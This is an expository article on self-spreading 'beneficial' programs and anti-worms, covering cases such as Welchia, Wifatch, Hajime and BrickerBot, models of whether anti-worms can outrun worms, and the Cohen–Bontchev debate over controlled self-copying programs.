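None of these questions is conclusive. Sobig also expired, some attackers reportedly patch unrelated holes, and an author can lie in a message. The question about access is the most informative, because somebody taking over a machine wants access to it. Welchia compares well on access but badly on telling the owner, since its author's only message was a line of text that never appeared on screen. It did leave, though months late, and it patched one of the two holes it used to get in.

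Max Butler's 1998 program patched vulnerable servers but also left a backdoor, and Butler was later convicted. The program would have looked like a cure to an administrator who checked only for the flaw. Such a patch makes the takeover more secure, because it keeps other intruders out and gives the owner less reason to look.

The Cheese worm of 2001 has a better claim to be a cure. It removed the Lion worm's backdoor, which was also its own way in. A rival would have done the same, but the anonymous author at least left a comment in the code explaining the worm's purpose. Removing the backdoor didn't fix the flaw that had let Lion in. Infected servers also went on scanning for others, so a stranger was still using their owners' machines.

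### Written or released? Code Green, CRclean and anti-Santy

In the summer of 2001 a worm called Code Red attacked Microsoft web servers, and at least two programmers wrote anti-worms against it. According to Szor, one of these anti-worms, Code Green, removed Code Red and the backdoors that other versions of it had installed, and downloaded Microsoft's patch.

Code Green was more open with owners than Welchia would be two years later. It carried a message that it had entered the system and tried to patch it, with details on how to uninstall the patch and where to read about it. Owners might still have objected, but they would have known what the worm had done. Welchia installed its patch in a way that made it hard to remove.

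It is less clear whether Code Green ever ran on a stranger's server. Szor writes as if it did, while Weaver and Ellis list it among anti-worms that were written, in contrast to those that were released. LinuxSecurity's *Automatic Patching* gives the most specific account. On 1 September 2001 somebody posted the source code to BugTraq, a security mailing list, and left readers to assemble and use it if they wanted. The code's author, who used the name Herbert HexXer, refused responsibility for any damage.

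It is well established that the code was posted, but not that anyone released the worm. Szor may only have been describing what the code was written to do. Posting it was still incautious, because any reader of the list could then decide whether to release the worm. The disclaimer would not have helped the owner of a damaged server.

The other program, CRclean, had a more careful author, who deliberately broke the code, according to LinuxSecurity. Readers could study the idea but could not simply run the program. A skilled programmer could presumably have repaired it, so the precaution mainly guarded against casual misuse.

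Weaver and Ellis do list the anti-Santy worm, which targeted Santy, a worm that attacked web forums in late 2004, as released. They say only that its alleged goal was to clean up an existing infection, which is not enough to answer any of the four questions.

### Wifatch and Hajime

*Good Worms Are a Bad Idea* (Seltzer, 2008) describes how researchers at TippingPoint, a security company, took over a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one person's control. They could have shut down the malicious program on those machines, but they left it running because they might have been liable for any damage. Seltzer agreed with their decision. He also doubted that the cure would last, because the machines were still vulnerable and many of their users would soon reinfect them.

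Still, Seltzer was uncomfortable with leaving the machines free to attack other people. He predicted that somebody would eventually release an "unbot" anonymously and that innocent people would suffer for it.

Linux.Wifatch nearly matched that prediction. It spread among home routers, cameras and similar devices, mostly those with weak or default passwords. An independent researcher noticed it on his own router in 2014. Symantec (2015) watched its network for several months and estimated its size at tens of thousands of devices.

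Symantec's analysts found no code in Wifatch for attacking anyone and saw no malicious activity on the network. Wifatch removed other malicious programs from its hosts. It also shut down Telnet, an old remote-login service that intruders often used, and left a message there telling owners to change their passwords and update the device's firmware (its built-in software). It could also set one make of video recorder to restart every week, perhaps to clear out any malicious program that it couldn't keep away.

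Its developers made little effort to hide how it worked, and left debugging messages in the code that made it easier to analyse. After Symantec's report, they published the source under a free-software licence, as SecurityWeek reported. They said they had kept quiet until then mainly to avoid attracting other malware authors.

But Wifatch also had several general-purpose backdoors. It accepted only commands that carried its authors' cryptographic signature, which others could not practically forge without a secret key. This kept other intruders from using the backdoors, but it did not protect the devices from the authors or anyone who stole the key.

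In answers that Symantec published, the program's authors wrote that owners could trust them not to do evil things, but that this was "of no help" because somebody might steal the key or, more likely, a bug might let anyone in. Asked whether owners should trust them, they answered "Of course not" and advised owners to secure their devices. They also accepted that an ethical program should ask before acting, and admitted that theirs didn't.

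Wifatch's creators felt bad about using other people's equipment but argued that the benefits outweighed it. They cited the bandwidth saved by removing other scanning programs, the electricity saved by stopping illegal bitcoin mining, and the prevented thefts of passwords and money. This is plausible, and Symantec reported no damage from Wifatch. But the creators gave no figures, and much of the benefit went to people other than the devices' owners. They wrote, "We co-opted your devices to help the general public (in a small way)". Owners might reasonably want to be asked before their devices are used this way.

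Researchers discovered Hajime in October 2016. It spread among the same kinds of devices as Mirai, a botnet that criminals used to flood websites with traffic, and tried the same list of default passwords plus two more. Symantec conservatively estimated that it had infected tens of thousands of devices, many of them in Brazil and Iran. SC Media's *Monster rivalry forming between IoT botnets Mirai and Hajime* gave a range of 130,000 to 185,000.

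Like Wifatch, Hajime had no attack code apart from what it needed to spread. It blocked four network ports that intruders commonly used, including some that Mirai targeted. About every ten minutes, it displayed a signed message on the device's terminal, beginning "Just a white hat, securing some systems." (A white hat is a hacker who means well.) Few people look at a router's terminal, and unlike the Wifatch message, this one contained no instructions for owners.

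Hajime's author also kept more control over infected devices and did more to hide the program. Hajime concealed its files and processes, and its author could open a command session on any infected device at any time or add new functions to the program. When researchers published a list of Hajime's bugs and ways to detect it, the author fixed the bugs and defeated the detection methods. The bug fixes may have helped the devices' owners, but defeating detection made it harder for them to discover that somebody else had control.

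| Program | Leaves when done | Author keeps access | Tells the owner | Repairs more than its own way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Green, as written | Not known | None reported | Yes, with instructions for undoing the patch | Yes, removed other backdoors |
| Welchia | In 2004, after a restart | No usable backdoor found | No | No, left its second way in open |
| Wifatch | No | Yes, through signed commands | Yes, with advice | Yes, removed other malicious programs |
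| Hajime | Only when the device restarts | Yes, in full | A message without advice | Yes, blocked several ports |

Wifatch and Hajime fail the first test partly because of the devices they ran on. Symantec explains that such programs usually changed only the device's working memory, so a restart restored the default password and reopened Telnet. Mirai might infect the device one day and Hajime the next. If the program had left as soon as it finished, the protection would soon have gone too. A lasting repair requires new firmware, but the procedure differs for each device and sometimes requires somebody to be physically present.

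An author who wants to protect such a device therefore has a reason to keep the program on it, and to keep access so they can send new instructions when new threats appear. An attacker would want both too. The evidence for Wifatch's good intentions is fairly strong, since its authors let others inspect their code and gave owners useful advice. Hajime's author offered little more than a claim of good intentions, and Symantec warned that if the author had a change of mind, they could turn the infected devices into a massive botnet.

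### BrickerBot

BrickerBot's author went further and "bricked" vulnerable devices, destroying them so that nobody could use them. The program overwrote a device's permanent storage with random data, according to BGD e-GOV CIRT's *BrickerBot Author Retires Claiming to Have Bricked over 10 Million IoTs*. Silicon UK reported that the author, who used the name Janit0r, told reporters that BrickerBot first tried to secure a device without damaging it, and that bricking was "plan B" for devices that probably couldn't be secured.

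BrickerBot may not have been a worm. *Internet Chemotherapy* (2017), a farewell essay signed "Dr Cyborkian a.k.a. janit0r", describes attacks from routers that the writer had already taken over, and says that he could commandeer hundreds of thousands of them. A device that no longer works can't pass on a copy, so the destructive part probably didn't spread from victim to victim. The essay also mentions an automated tool for moving through an internet provider's network from a single router, but doesn't say whether it copied itself.

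The scale is uncertain too. Janit0r claimed 200,000 disabled devices by January 2017, more than 2 million by late April and over 10 million by December. The essay gives device counts for only two episodes, a few hundred thousand modems in India and more than a million cameras and video recorders over three weeks in the autumn. These add up to perhaps 1.5 million. The essay also mentions hundreds of other attacks on providers, so the claimed 10 million is possible, but it rests on the author's word.

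Independent measurements show that the attacks took place, but not how many succeeded. Radware, the security company that named BrickerBot, recorded 1,895 attempts against its decoy devices in March 2017, according to IBTimes UK's *BrickerBot*. An expert CyberScoop interviewed that year knew of no users reporting real damage. This is weak evidence that the attacks were harmless, because people whose cameras stop working usually assume the camera is faulty.

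Janit0r's own list of results includes considerable harm. The attack on the Indian modems made national news. In August, he wrote, a few million customers of the Venezuelan company Movilnet lost mobile phone service. He decided that he needed better ways to recognise risky targets only after finding that some of the passwords on hacked cameras strongly suggested airports and other important facilities. Pascal Geenens of Radware shared this worry, saying "There is no control on what gets destroyed" and asking what would happen if the program reached medical or emergency equipment.

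Radware's *BrickerBot.3* reproduces comments in which Janit0r called the project "Internet Chemotherapy", a harsh treatment that nobody would give to a healthy patient. In this comparison, the patient is the internet, and the owner's device is one of the cells that the treatment kills. The device was neither cured nor taken over, though Janit0r did take over the routers from which he launched the attacks.

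As evidence that his campaign worked, Janit0r cited reports by Akamai, a company that carries much of the web's traffic. Akamai had recorded 89% fewer very large flooding attacks in the first quarter of 2017 than a year earlier, and none in the second quarter. The timing fits, but Mirai had not yet appeared in early 2016, so something other than its decline must have contributed to the fall. Janit0r's campaign against other botnets may have been part of it, but he also noted that another company, Cloudflare, thought a change in its own policies might partly explain the drop it saw.

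F5's *BrickerBot* called even the full 10 million barely a blip among all the connected devices then in use. The number of vulnerable devices would be a better comparison, since most connected devices were not open to attack. Still, Janit0r himself called the work a temporary "band-aid". In the last two months of the project, a new version of Mirai called Satori grew quickly by using a previously unknown flaw.

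## Whether an anti-worm can outrun the worm it fights

Welchia appeared a week after Blaster, too late to protect most of the machines that Blaster infected. An anti-worm that reached vulnerable computers first could prevent infections instead of cleaning them up. Researchers have tried to work out whether one could get there first, and their answers depend heavily on what they assume about the two worms.

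### How a scanning worm grows

Suppose that *N* computers have the flaw that a worm uses, and that *I* of them are infected at time *t*. Each copy of the worm sends *s* scans per second to addresses picked at random from *A* possible addresses. The chance that a scan finds a vulnerable computer without the worm is (*N* − *I*)/*A*, so the number of infected machines grows at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = (*s*/*A*) × *I* × (*N* − *I*)

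Early on, when almost all the vulnerable computers are uninfected, each copy produces about *sN*/*A* new copies per second. This is the growth rate, *r*, and the number of copies doubles every 0.69/*r* seconds. As uninfected computers run out, more scans are wasted and growth slows to zero.

Toyoizumi and Kara (2002), in *Predators*, noted that Code Red's spread had followed an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve. The curve that fitted it had 510,000 vulnerable machines and a growth rate of 1.8 per hour, so the number of infected machines doubled about every 23 minutes at first.

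### A head start of 30 machines

Weaver and Ellis simulated a much faster worm. They assumed 300,000 vulnerable hosts, 200 scans per second from each copy and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) Internet addresses. The growth rate is therefore 200 × 300,000 / 2³², or 0.014 per second. The worm doubles about every 50 seconds and infects half the vulnerable hosts within about 15 minutes.

They then released an equally fast anti-worm from a single machine, once the malicious worm had reached 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the hosts. The three later releases made almost no difference. Even the earliest one saved less than 3% of the hosts in the median of 100 runs.

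At 0.01%, the malicious worm is on only 30 machines, but an anti-worm starting from one machine needs nearly five doublings, or about four minutes, to reach that number. It never makes up this time, because both worms scan for the same uninfected hosts and every copy of either worm is equally likely to find the next one. Both therefore grow by the same percentage, and the ratio between them stays at about 30 to 1. When the uninfected hosts run out, the anti-worm is on about one in 31 machines, or 3.2%.

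That figure is an average. A single copy takes 72 seconds on average to find its first host, but it may take more or less time, and the spread that follows multiplies the effect. The same assumptions give a median of 2.3%, which fits the simulation, while about one run in 20 would save more than 9%.

If the two worms start together, the anti-worm saves half the hosts on average, but luck matters even more in this case. With one copy of each at the start, every possible split is equally likely, so the anti-worm might save 5% of the hosts or 95%.

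Four minutes is also very little time to detect a new worm and release an anti-worm. Weaver and Ellis noted that the best detection systems still raised a false alarm slightly more than once a day. If alarms automatically released an anti-worm, a false one could disrupt the network when there was no worm to fight.

### What extra speed would buy

Supporters of anti-worms can reject the assumption of equal speed. An anti-worm that grows twice as fast multiplies by 100 in the time the malicious worm multiplies by 10. The table applies this to the same 300,000 hosts.

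| Malicious worm at release | Lead in machines | Saved at equal speed | Saved at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 30 | 3.2% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 0.3% | 58% |
| 1% | 3,000 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 10% | 30,000 | 0.003% | 0.03% |

A faster anti-worm can overcome a small lead, but once the worm has infected 1% of the hosts, even an anti-worm that spreads twice as fast is nearly useless. This worm would reach 1% in about ten minutes.

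Weaver and Ellis assumed that the worm and the anti-worm would spread at the same speed, because an attacker could copy any trick that made the anti-worm faster, such as preparing a list of vulnerable machines in advance. This assumption is sensible for planning against future worms, but it is less convincing for a worm already released, because its author can't easily speed up the copies already running. Some real worms were also slow. Code Red would have taken nearly two hours to grow from one machine to 30.

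An anti-worm often has to use the same flaw as the worm it fights, and the flaw partly determines how fast it can spread. Slammer, a very fast worm of January 2003, could infect a computer with one short message. Other worms had to open a connection and wait for a reply, and an anti-worm that used their flaws would have to do the same.

Faster scanning also creates more traffic. If 300,000 infected machines each send 200 scans per second, the network carries 60 million scans per second, whichever worm is sending them. An anti-worm that scans twice as often to get ahead would send up to 120 million. Weaver and Ellis pointed out that an anti-Slammer released alongside Slammer would have been just as disruptive until it stopped spreading. Its author could have made it slow down on congested networks, but then Slammer would have spread faster than it did.

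### Cleaning infected machines as well

In Weaver and Ellis's simulation, the anti-worm protected only hosts that the other worm had not reached. An anti-worm that also removes the other worm, as Welchia did, doesn't need to arrive first.

If Weaver and Ellis's anti-worm could clean every infected machine it found, it would eventually take over all 300,000 hosts, despite the malicious worm's 30-machine lead. But the malicious worm would have infected about 89% of the hosts first, for a little under five minutes each on average. That would be a great improvement if the attacker wanted to use the machines for months, but five minutes is long enough to steal passwords or delete files.

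In *Modeling and Analysis of Worm Interactions (War of the Worms)*, Sapon Tanachaiwiwat and Ahmed Helmy simulated 1,000 vulnerable computers, a malicious worm, and an anti-worm that started at the same time and removed it. When the two worms were equally fast, the malicious worm still infected 35% of the computers at some point. When the anti-worm was twice as fast, the figure fell to 2%.

These results depend on generous assumptions. The anti-worm always recognised the other worm, carried the patch and installed it instantly without a restart. In the main tests, every address that either worm scanned belonged to a vulnerable computer, so the whole outbreak took seconds. Keeping total infections below half required releasing the anti-worm within half a second.

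Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy put the patch inside the anti-worm because thousands of copies downloading it from one server could overwhelm the server. But a larger program takes longer to send. On the slowest links they tested, tripling the anti-worm's size from 404 to 1,212 bytes, still far smaller than real patches, made infections last about 50% longer.

They also tested local scanning, in which a worm concentrates on addresses in its own network. An anti-worm that scanned twice as fast as its opponent and sent 60% of its scans locally could limit infections to 2.2% of the computers if the malicious worm scanned entirely at random. When the malicious worm sent half its own scans locally, the anti-worm could limit infections to 80% at best. This supports Weaver and Ellis's point that attackers can use the same techniques.

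Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) tried to shorten the reaction time by turning a captured worm into an anti-worm that removes the original. They tested the method in simulations of Code Red, Blaster and Slammer, using several ways of spreading, and examined the effect on the network. Reusing the attacker's code saves the time needed to write a new exploit. But if the anti-worm also searches for targets the same way, it spreads no faster than the original, which still has a head start.

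Weaver and Ellis explain that Slammer, and Blaster on Windows 2000, left the attacked program unable to accept the same attack again. An anti-worm that used the original flaw could therefore protect uninfected machines but could not get into infected ones to clean them. Other worms close the flaw deliberately. The models that include cleaning therefore apply mainly to malicious worms that leave open the flaw they used.

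Nicol and Liljenstam, in *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense*, compared several ways of attacking a worm, including removing it from infected hosts and patching other hosts without their owners' knowledge. They proved that these methods can be ranked by effectiveness, but thought legal and ethical objections might limit the methods to networks owned by one company or government agency.

### Predators that copy themselves only after a kill

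Toyoizumi and Kara wanted to reduce the traffic an anti-worm creates. An anti-worm that spreads to every vulnerable machine fills the network with copies, even in places the original worm never reached. They proposed a "predator" that would copy itself only after finding and removing a virus, a term they also used for Code Red.

They modelled it with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for predators and prey:

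d*x*/d*t* = *rx* − *axy*

d*y*/d*t* = *bxy*

Here *x* is the number of infected machines, *y* is the number of predators and *r* is the virus's growth rate. The predatory rate, *a*, is the rate at which one predator finds and cleans a given infected machine. The multiplication rate, *b*, is *a* times the average number of copies a predator makes after each kill. The virus keeps growing until there are *r*/*a* predators, after which they remove it faster than it spreads.

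Toyoizumi and Kara chose *b* to minimize the peak combined number of viruses and predators. If *b* is too small, the virus spreads widely, and if it is too large, there is an outbreak of predators. For Code Red they set *r* at 2 per hour and *a* at 0.01. Starting with 100 infected machines and one predator, the best *b* was slightly less than one new predator per kill. They calculated that the combined number of viruses and predators would then never have exceeded about 2,000, whereas the real Code Red infected 359,000 machines.

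This result depends almost entirely on the value of *a*. Code Red grew at 1.8 per hour among 510,000 vulnerable machines, so each copy found any given machine at a rate of about 0.0000035 per hour. The predator would find a given infected machine nearly 3,000 times as fast. Toyoizumi and Kara considered their predatory rate low because it was much smaller than the virus's growth rate, but the two aren't comparable, because the predatory rate is for finding a single machine and the growth rate is for finding any vulnerable machine.

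If the predator searched only as well as Code Red, *r*/*a* would be about 510,000. The virus would not begin to decline until there were as many predators as vulnerable machines, so the saving in traffic would disappear.

A predator might search better than that by looking for the messages that infected machines send when they scan, as Toyoizumi and Kara suggested. But each copy of the predator would receive very few of these messages, so predators would probably need a monitoring system to direct them to infected machines.

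With such a system, predators might not need to copy themselves. Toyoizumi and Kara proved that if there are more than *r*/*a* predators at the start, which is 200 in their example, the best multiplication rate is zero. Anyone able to run a few hundred ordinary cleaning programs could do without the anti-worm. Predators also never disappear in their equations, so more than 1,500 would still be running after the last virus was gone.

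*Using Predators to Combat Worms and Viruses* (2004) took the idea further in simulations. It argued for predators on the grounds that central patch servers become bottlenecks during a large attack, and that no practical number of extra servers would solve the problem. Researchers have continued to model related contests, such as the one between a spreading virus and a spreading patch in *Distributed interaction between computer virus and patch* (2017).

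### Waiting to be attacked

An anti-worm can also reduce traffic by not scanning. It waits on a host until an infected machine attacks, then uses the same flaw to enter the attacker, clean it and leave a copy of itself there. CRclean, which its author deliberately broke before publishing, followed this design. Only the malicious worm scans, and its scans decline as the anti-worm removes it.

This anti-worm starts very slowly, because it can't spread quickly until the malicious worm is common. If someone places one copy in Weaver and Ellis's network at the beginning of the outbreak, the number of copies doubles, on average, only each time the number of untouched hosts halves. There are about two copies when half the hosts are infected. The malicious worm would reach more than 99% of the hosts before it began to decline. The anti-worm could then clean nearly all of them in about another quarter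 of an hour, provided the flaw was still open.

Decoys can start with far more addresses. In *Disabling Worms With Honeypots*, Provos (2004) uses virtual honeypots, which are simulated computers set up to attract attackers. A honeypot immunises any infected machine that contacts it. Nothing in this design copies itself, so it isn't an anti-worm in the strict sense.

Provos used a standard epidemic model, in which an outbreak can grow only if infected machines infect others faster than they recover. With random scanning, an infected machine is as likely to contact a given decoy as a given vulnerable host, so stopping the outbreak takes at least as many decoy addresses as vulnerable hosts. For Weaver and Ellis's worm, that is 300,000 addresses, less than 0.01% of the total. With 200,000, the worm would still infect about 58% of the vulnerable hosts.

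Decoys could therefore plausibly stop a randomly scanning worm without adding scans, but they need a working cure and would be far less effective against a worm that mostly scanned its own network. They still change other people's computers without permission.

A proposal to use decoys differently led to an argument about what counted as an anti-worm. Honeypots would detect a virus and send out a countermeasure, an idea Schneier criticised in *Benevolent Worms*, a blog post of December 2005. In a simulated network of 50,000 computers, 0.4% of them honeypots, the virus infected 5% of the computers before the system stopped it. With 200 million computers and the same proportion of honeypots, it infected only 0.001%.

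Bruce Schneier, a security expert, took this for another plan to release helpful worms. Weaver replied in the comments that it looked more like distribution to computers whose owners had agreed to take part. Eran Shir, one of the researchers, then explained that the system would distribute a signature, a small data file for recognising the virus, rather than a worm or a patch.

Weaver also gave a rule that helps explain the results. If somebody monitors *K* addresses, a randomly scanning worm should hit one of them when it has infected about 1/*K* of the vulnerable hosts. The smaller network had 200 honeypots and the larger one had 800,000, so the larger one could detect a worm at a much earlier stage. By the same rule, monitoring about 10,000 addresses would be enough to detect Weaver and Ellis's worm when it had infected 0.01% of the vulnerable hosts. Reacting correctly before the worm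 doubled several more times would be harder.

### The Microsoft paper and the "friendly worm"

Another way to spread faster is to waste fewer scans. In *Sampling Strategies for Epidemic-Style Information Dissemination*, Vojnović, Gupta and colleagues (2008) studied how to reach a given share of computers with as few scans as possible.

Computers are unevenly distributed among network addresses. In one set of data, 117 million addresses that had contacted Microsoft's update service in a day fell into only 17,503 of 65,536 large address blocks. About 55,000 machines infected by the Witty worm fell into 5,271 blocks. A program that skipped the blocks without infected machines would have needed about one-twelfth as many random probes to find the Witty machines, so it could have grown 12 times as fast without scanning more often.

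Vojnović and colleagues proved that the best method is always to probe the blocks with the highest density of unreached computers. Choosing the right blocks mattered much more than dividing the probes precisely among them. But old data could be a poor guide. Only one block was among the ten densest for both the update service and Hotmail, Microsoft's email service. About 30% of the Hotmail addresses were in blocks with no addresses in a third set of data, from firewalls and intrusion detectors.

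They therefore designed methods that learn from their own results. In the most successful one, a program probes at random until it finds a new computer, then keeps probing the same block. After a fixed number of failures in a row, it returns to random probing. On the update-service data, this came close to the best possible result without any prior information. Both an anti-worm and the worm it was fighting could use the method.

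The paper was about spreading information in general. Vojnović and colleagues gave maintaining databases and streaming broadcasts as examples of possible uses, and they also hoped to help people design defences against worms. The hosts still to be reached were ones "interested in receiving" the information, so the mathematics did not require breaking into computers. But the researchers called these hosts "susceptible" and the ones already reached "infected", and they compared their methods with those of real worms.

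In *Friendly 'worms' could spread software fixes*, published in New Scientist on 14 February 2008, Simonite (2008) reported that the researchers wanted software updates to behave more like worms. The article described the search methods fairly accurately and quoted Milan Vojnović on reducing traffic. It also quoted Chuanyi Ji of Georgia Tech, who was not an author of the paper, as saying that a "perfect worm" could deliver patches faster than an attacking worm could spread.

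The story became less accurate as others repeated it. Slashdot's *'Friendly' Worms Could Spread Software Fixes* (2008) raised the prospect of "worm races" between attackers and helpful worms. The next day, Oneindia's *Friendly computer 'worms' may help spread software fixes* (2008) said Microsoft's experts were trying to develop such worms. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft research revives 'friendly worm' ideas* (2008) called the research a proposal to spread patches with worm techniques.

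On 19 February Schneier quoted the New Scientist story and called using worms to distribute software "a stupid idea". He repeated his 2003 argument that good software distribution lets people choose what to install, adapts to each computer, is easy to stop or undo, and keeps track of what has been installed where. He thought these features make it harder for a worm to spread, and that whatever helps a worm spread makes it worse at distributing software.

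That is a strong objection to a program like Welchia, but it hardly applies to the Microsoft paper. Several readers told Schneier so, and one complained that checking would have taken less than a minute. That day, Schneier added a link to Microsoft's denial that it was working on such a worm. Vojnović and colleagues put a notice at the front of their paper saying that it was basic research, with no current plans for use in Microsoft products. Dark Reading's *microsoft moves to squash friendly worm* (2008) interpreted the response as Microsoft backing away from the idea.

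The journalists had some excuse, since the paper used the language of infection and patches were an obvious application. Vojnović had also studied a race between patches and worms in *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches* (Vojnović and Ganesh, 2005), but there dedicated servers distributed the warnings and patches, so the defence didn't need to break into anyone's computer.

Harley, an antivirus researcher, found the paper much more abstract than the news stories had suggested. He still doubted that a helpful worm could keep its advantage in speed, because meeting the legal and ethical objections would require so many disclaimers and requests for confirmation that even the fastest method of spreading would become slow.

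James Turner, an analyst quoted in Espiner's *Microsoft slammed for 'stupid' friendly-worm idea*, suggested asking users for permission once, when they set up an account. That would avoid the delay Harley described but would also remove the need for a worm.

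## Whether control can be built into a program that copies itself

Asking users for permission, as Turner suggested, was an old idea. Fred Cohen made it part of a beneficial virus in the 1980s, and he later proposed other ways to keep a self-copying program under control. In reply, Vesselin Bontchev described in detail what such controls would have to achieve.

### Cohen's beneficial viruses

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, wrote mostly about the dangers of viruses. He showed that a virus can reach everyone who shares programs, directly or through other people, and that no program can reliably detect every virus. But he also wrote that a virus need not be harmful, and gave the example of one that compresses program files to save disk space.

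When somebody ran an infected program, this virus would look for a program file that didn't yet carry its mark. With the user's permission, it would compress that file and attach a copy of itself to the front. It would then unpack and run the program the user had started. Cohen cited studies suggesting that this could save over half the space that program files use on an average system. He described the slowdown inconsistently, writing first that infected programs would run slightly slower and then that users would experience significant delays.

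Because the virus asked permission first, Cohen did not consider it a Trojan horse. But asking did little to limit its spread. The mark kept the virus from compressing a file twice, but nothing limited how many files or computers it could reach. If one user agreed to compress a shared program, everyone else who ran that program would also run the virus, which would then ask to compress their files.

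Cohen's maintenance program of 1991, which would spread through a network deleting temporary files, had stronger controls. As Bontchev describes it, the program looked for a file with a particular name before working on a machine, which the administrator had created as an invitation. Each copy also recorded how much work it had done, and a built-in mechanism ended copies that did too little.

Cohen meant this last rule to match the number of copies to the amount of work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a copy must delete 100 temporary files an hour to survive and that the network produces 5,000 an hour. About 50 copies can survive. If the network produces half as many files, about half the copies will end without anyone having to count them.

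However, under this rule a copy survives by deleting files, whether or not the deletions are useful. If a fault made one copy treat ordinary documents as temporary files, that copy would always have plenty to delete. It would survive while the correct copies ended, and its own copies would inherit the fault.

Besides programs that tidy disks, Cohen imagined ones that would find idle computers, copy themselves there in huge numbers and work together on very large problems, according to IT World Canada's *Viruses*. He developed his ideas in two books in 1994, but WeLiveSecurity's *worms and leeches* (2008) notes that malware researchers generally react to them with distaste. In *Interview with Fred Cohen*, he complained that many people in computer security had blackballed him for refusing to renounce his views.

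*It's Alive* gave critics a better reason for doubt. Crockford noted in his review that one of Cohen's own benign viruses had corrupted the password file on every machine on his network. Cohen also printed several small viruses with built-in conditions that he called "safeties". With these, he wrote, "the only way a virus can escape is through neglect or malice".

Crockford did not find this reassuring, and neglect and malice are the main things a safeguard has to withstand. A condition such as the invitation file also controls only where a program runs, so it would not stop a faulty program from corrupting the password file on a machine whose administrator had invited it.

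### Twelve objections

Bontchev sorted the objections he had collected from an online forum into a list of twelve. Twenty years later, Cobb and Lee wrote in *Malware is Called Malicious for a Reason* (2014) that they had seen no change in the consensus among antivirus researchers. The two worked for the antivirus company ESET, and they recommended Bontchev's list to governments considering using malicious software for their own ends.

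Six of the objections are technical. A virus's writer can't control where it spreads, and antivirus software can't easily tell a good virus from a bad one. Copying uses processor time, memory and disk space. A writer who discovers a bug has no practical way to recall or replace every copy. The virus may also stop other software from working. Finally, a program that doesn't copy itself could do the same job.

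Another four objections are ethical or legal. The virus changes people's data without authorization, and they may lose their rights to a program or to technical support for it. An attacker could add harmful code to the virus. It also gives irresponsible virus writers an excuse to call their work research. The last two objections are psychological. Users stop trusting their machines, and most people will reject anything called a virus.

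The point about technical support came from a real case. A lawyer with poor sight used software that displayed documents in large print. When a fairly harmless virus infected the lawyer's computer, the company that made the software refused to help until somebody had removed the virus and reinstalled the software from clean originals.

Even a virus that asks permission before infecting a program can cause trouble. Bontchev imagined a hospital computer that must urgently run a program to keep a patient alive. The virus interrupts with a request to infect the program, and nobody is there to answer. The example is extreme, but many ordinary servers also run unattended.

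The table gives Bontchev's verdicts on Cruncher, on Mark Ludwig's disk-encrypting virus and on Cohen's maintenance program. A dash means he did not discuss the point.

| Objection | Cruncher | Ludwig's virus | Maintenance program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of control | Fails | Fails | Partly passes |
| Hard to tell from bad viruses | Fails | Fails | Partly passes |
| Wasted resources | Fails | Passes | Fails |
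| Bugs hard to fix after release | Fails | – | Partly passes |
| Conflicts with other software | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| No better than an ordinary program | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Unauthorized changes to data | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Copyright and support | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Possible misuse | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Excuse for virus writers | Fails | Fails | – |
| Loss of trust | – | Fails | – |
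| Bad name | – | Fails | Fails |

Cruncher's author tried to give users some control. A user could set it to install itself without asking, but there was no setting to make it stay out and stop asking, which Bontchev thought should have been the default. Some programs also stopped working once Cruncher had compressed them. An ordinary compression program would have broken them too, but its user would have been less likely to compress them by accident.

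Ludwig's virus encrypted each disk it infected, using a password the user supplied. Encryption was so slow that the virus was practical only with its automatic spreading switched off. Only the original copy came with instructions, which Ludwig considered vital. Bontchev adds that people who promoted the virus never used it themselves, "because it is a virus".

The only objection that applies to all three programs is that an ordinary program could do the job at least as well. Better engineering might answer most of the other technical objections, but it would not give anyone a reason to prefer a virus to a disk compressor or a scheduled cleaning program.

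### Nothing enters without an invitation

Bontchev still thought a beneficial self-copying program was possible. He suggested starting with a useful program that met all the objections and only then asking whether self-copying would improve it. Like Wifatch's commands, his design relies on digital signatures that anyone can check with a public key.

The program would reach a new machine in these steps:

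1. The producer places the program in a public repository, which passes it to other repositories. The producer also publishes a signed announcement containing the program's public key.
2. An administrator who wants the program checks the announcement and posts a signed invitation. It names the program, the site and the route by which the program may enter.
3. The nearest repository sends the program by that route.
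4. The receiving system checks the program's signature before accepting it.
5. If the administrator agrees, the new site can pass the program on to nearby sites that have also invited it.

The program would not install itself without a valid invitation. The same network would carry signed updates and stop commands. Local administrators could also stop the program on their own machines. Their commands would be signed with the machine's key so that an attacker couldn't switch off a program the site relied on.

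Kelman (1997), in *The Regulation of Virus Research and the Prosecution for Unlawful Research?*, lists the four conditions that Bontchev ended with. A good virus must wait for an active invitation, prove its identity cryptographically, leave other programs unmodified and not be called a virus. Bontchev included the last condition because he believed that no amount of public education would repair the word's reputation.

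Kelman drew the opposite conclusion from the design, that no virus could be safe in practice. He compared beneficial viruses to high-alumina cement, which makes sound buildings if workers mix and cure it properly. He wrote that the UK had banned it in construction because workers make mistakes. He argued that a mistake in any of the controls could similarly make a safe virus dangerous.

Kelman was right that the design depends on many details, but the harm depends on how they fail. A machine that rejects everything it can't verify will keep out a program with a damaged signature, while a mistake that makes the machine accept everything could be as bad as Kelman feared. Ordinary software updates rely on similar signature checks and carry the same risk. Kelman also wrote that the only use Bontchev could foresee was destroying harmful viruses, although Bontchev had said that the approach could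 distribute any kind of software.

### What each control needs, and how it can fail

An invitation works only if the owner understands what they are agreeing to and the program can check that the invitation is genuine. Cohen's maintenance program checked only for a file with a particular name. Anyone who could create that file could invite the program, and an administrator who set up a new machine by copying an old one's disk would copy the invitation too.

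The maintenance program also checked for the invitation itself. Bontchev pointed out that an attacker could easily remove this check because the program was a script. At PARC, the software already running on each Alto controlled whether the machine would restart for a worm, so a corrupted worm couldn't skip that step. A check on the host is generally safer than one inside the visiting program, because a fault in the program can disable the check.

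If many beneficial programs kept searching the Internet for machines whose administrators had invited them, the searches could overload the network, much as Welchia's pings did. Bontchev therefore wanted administrators to send their invitations out.

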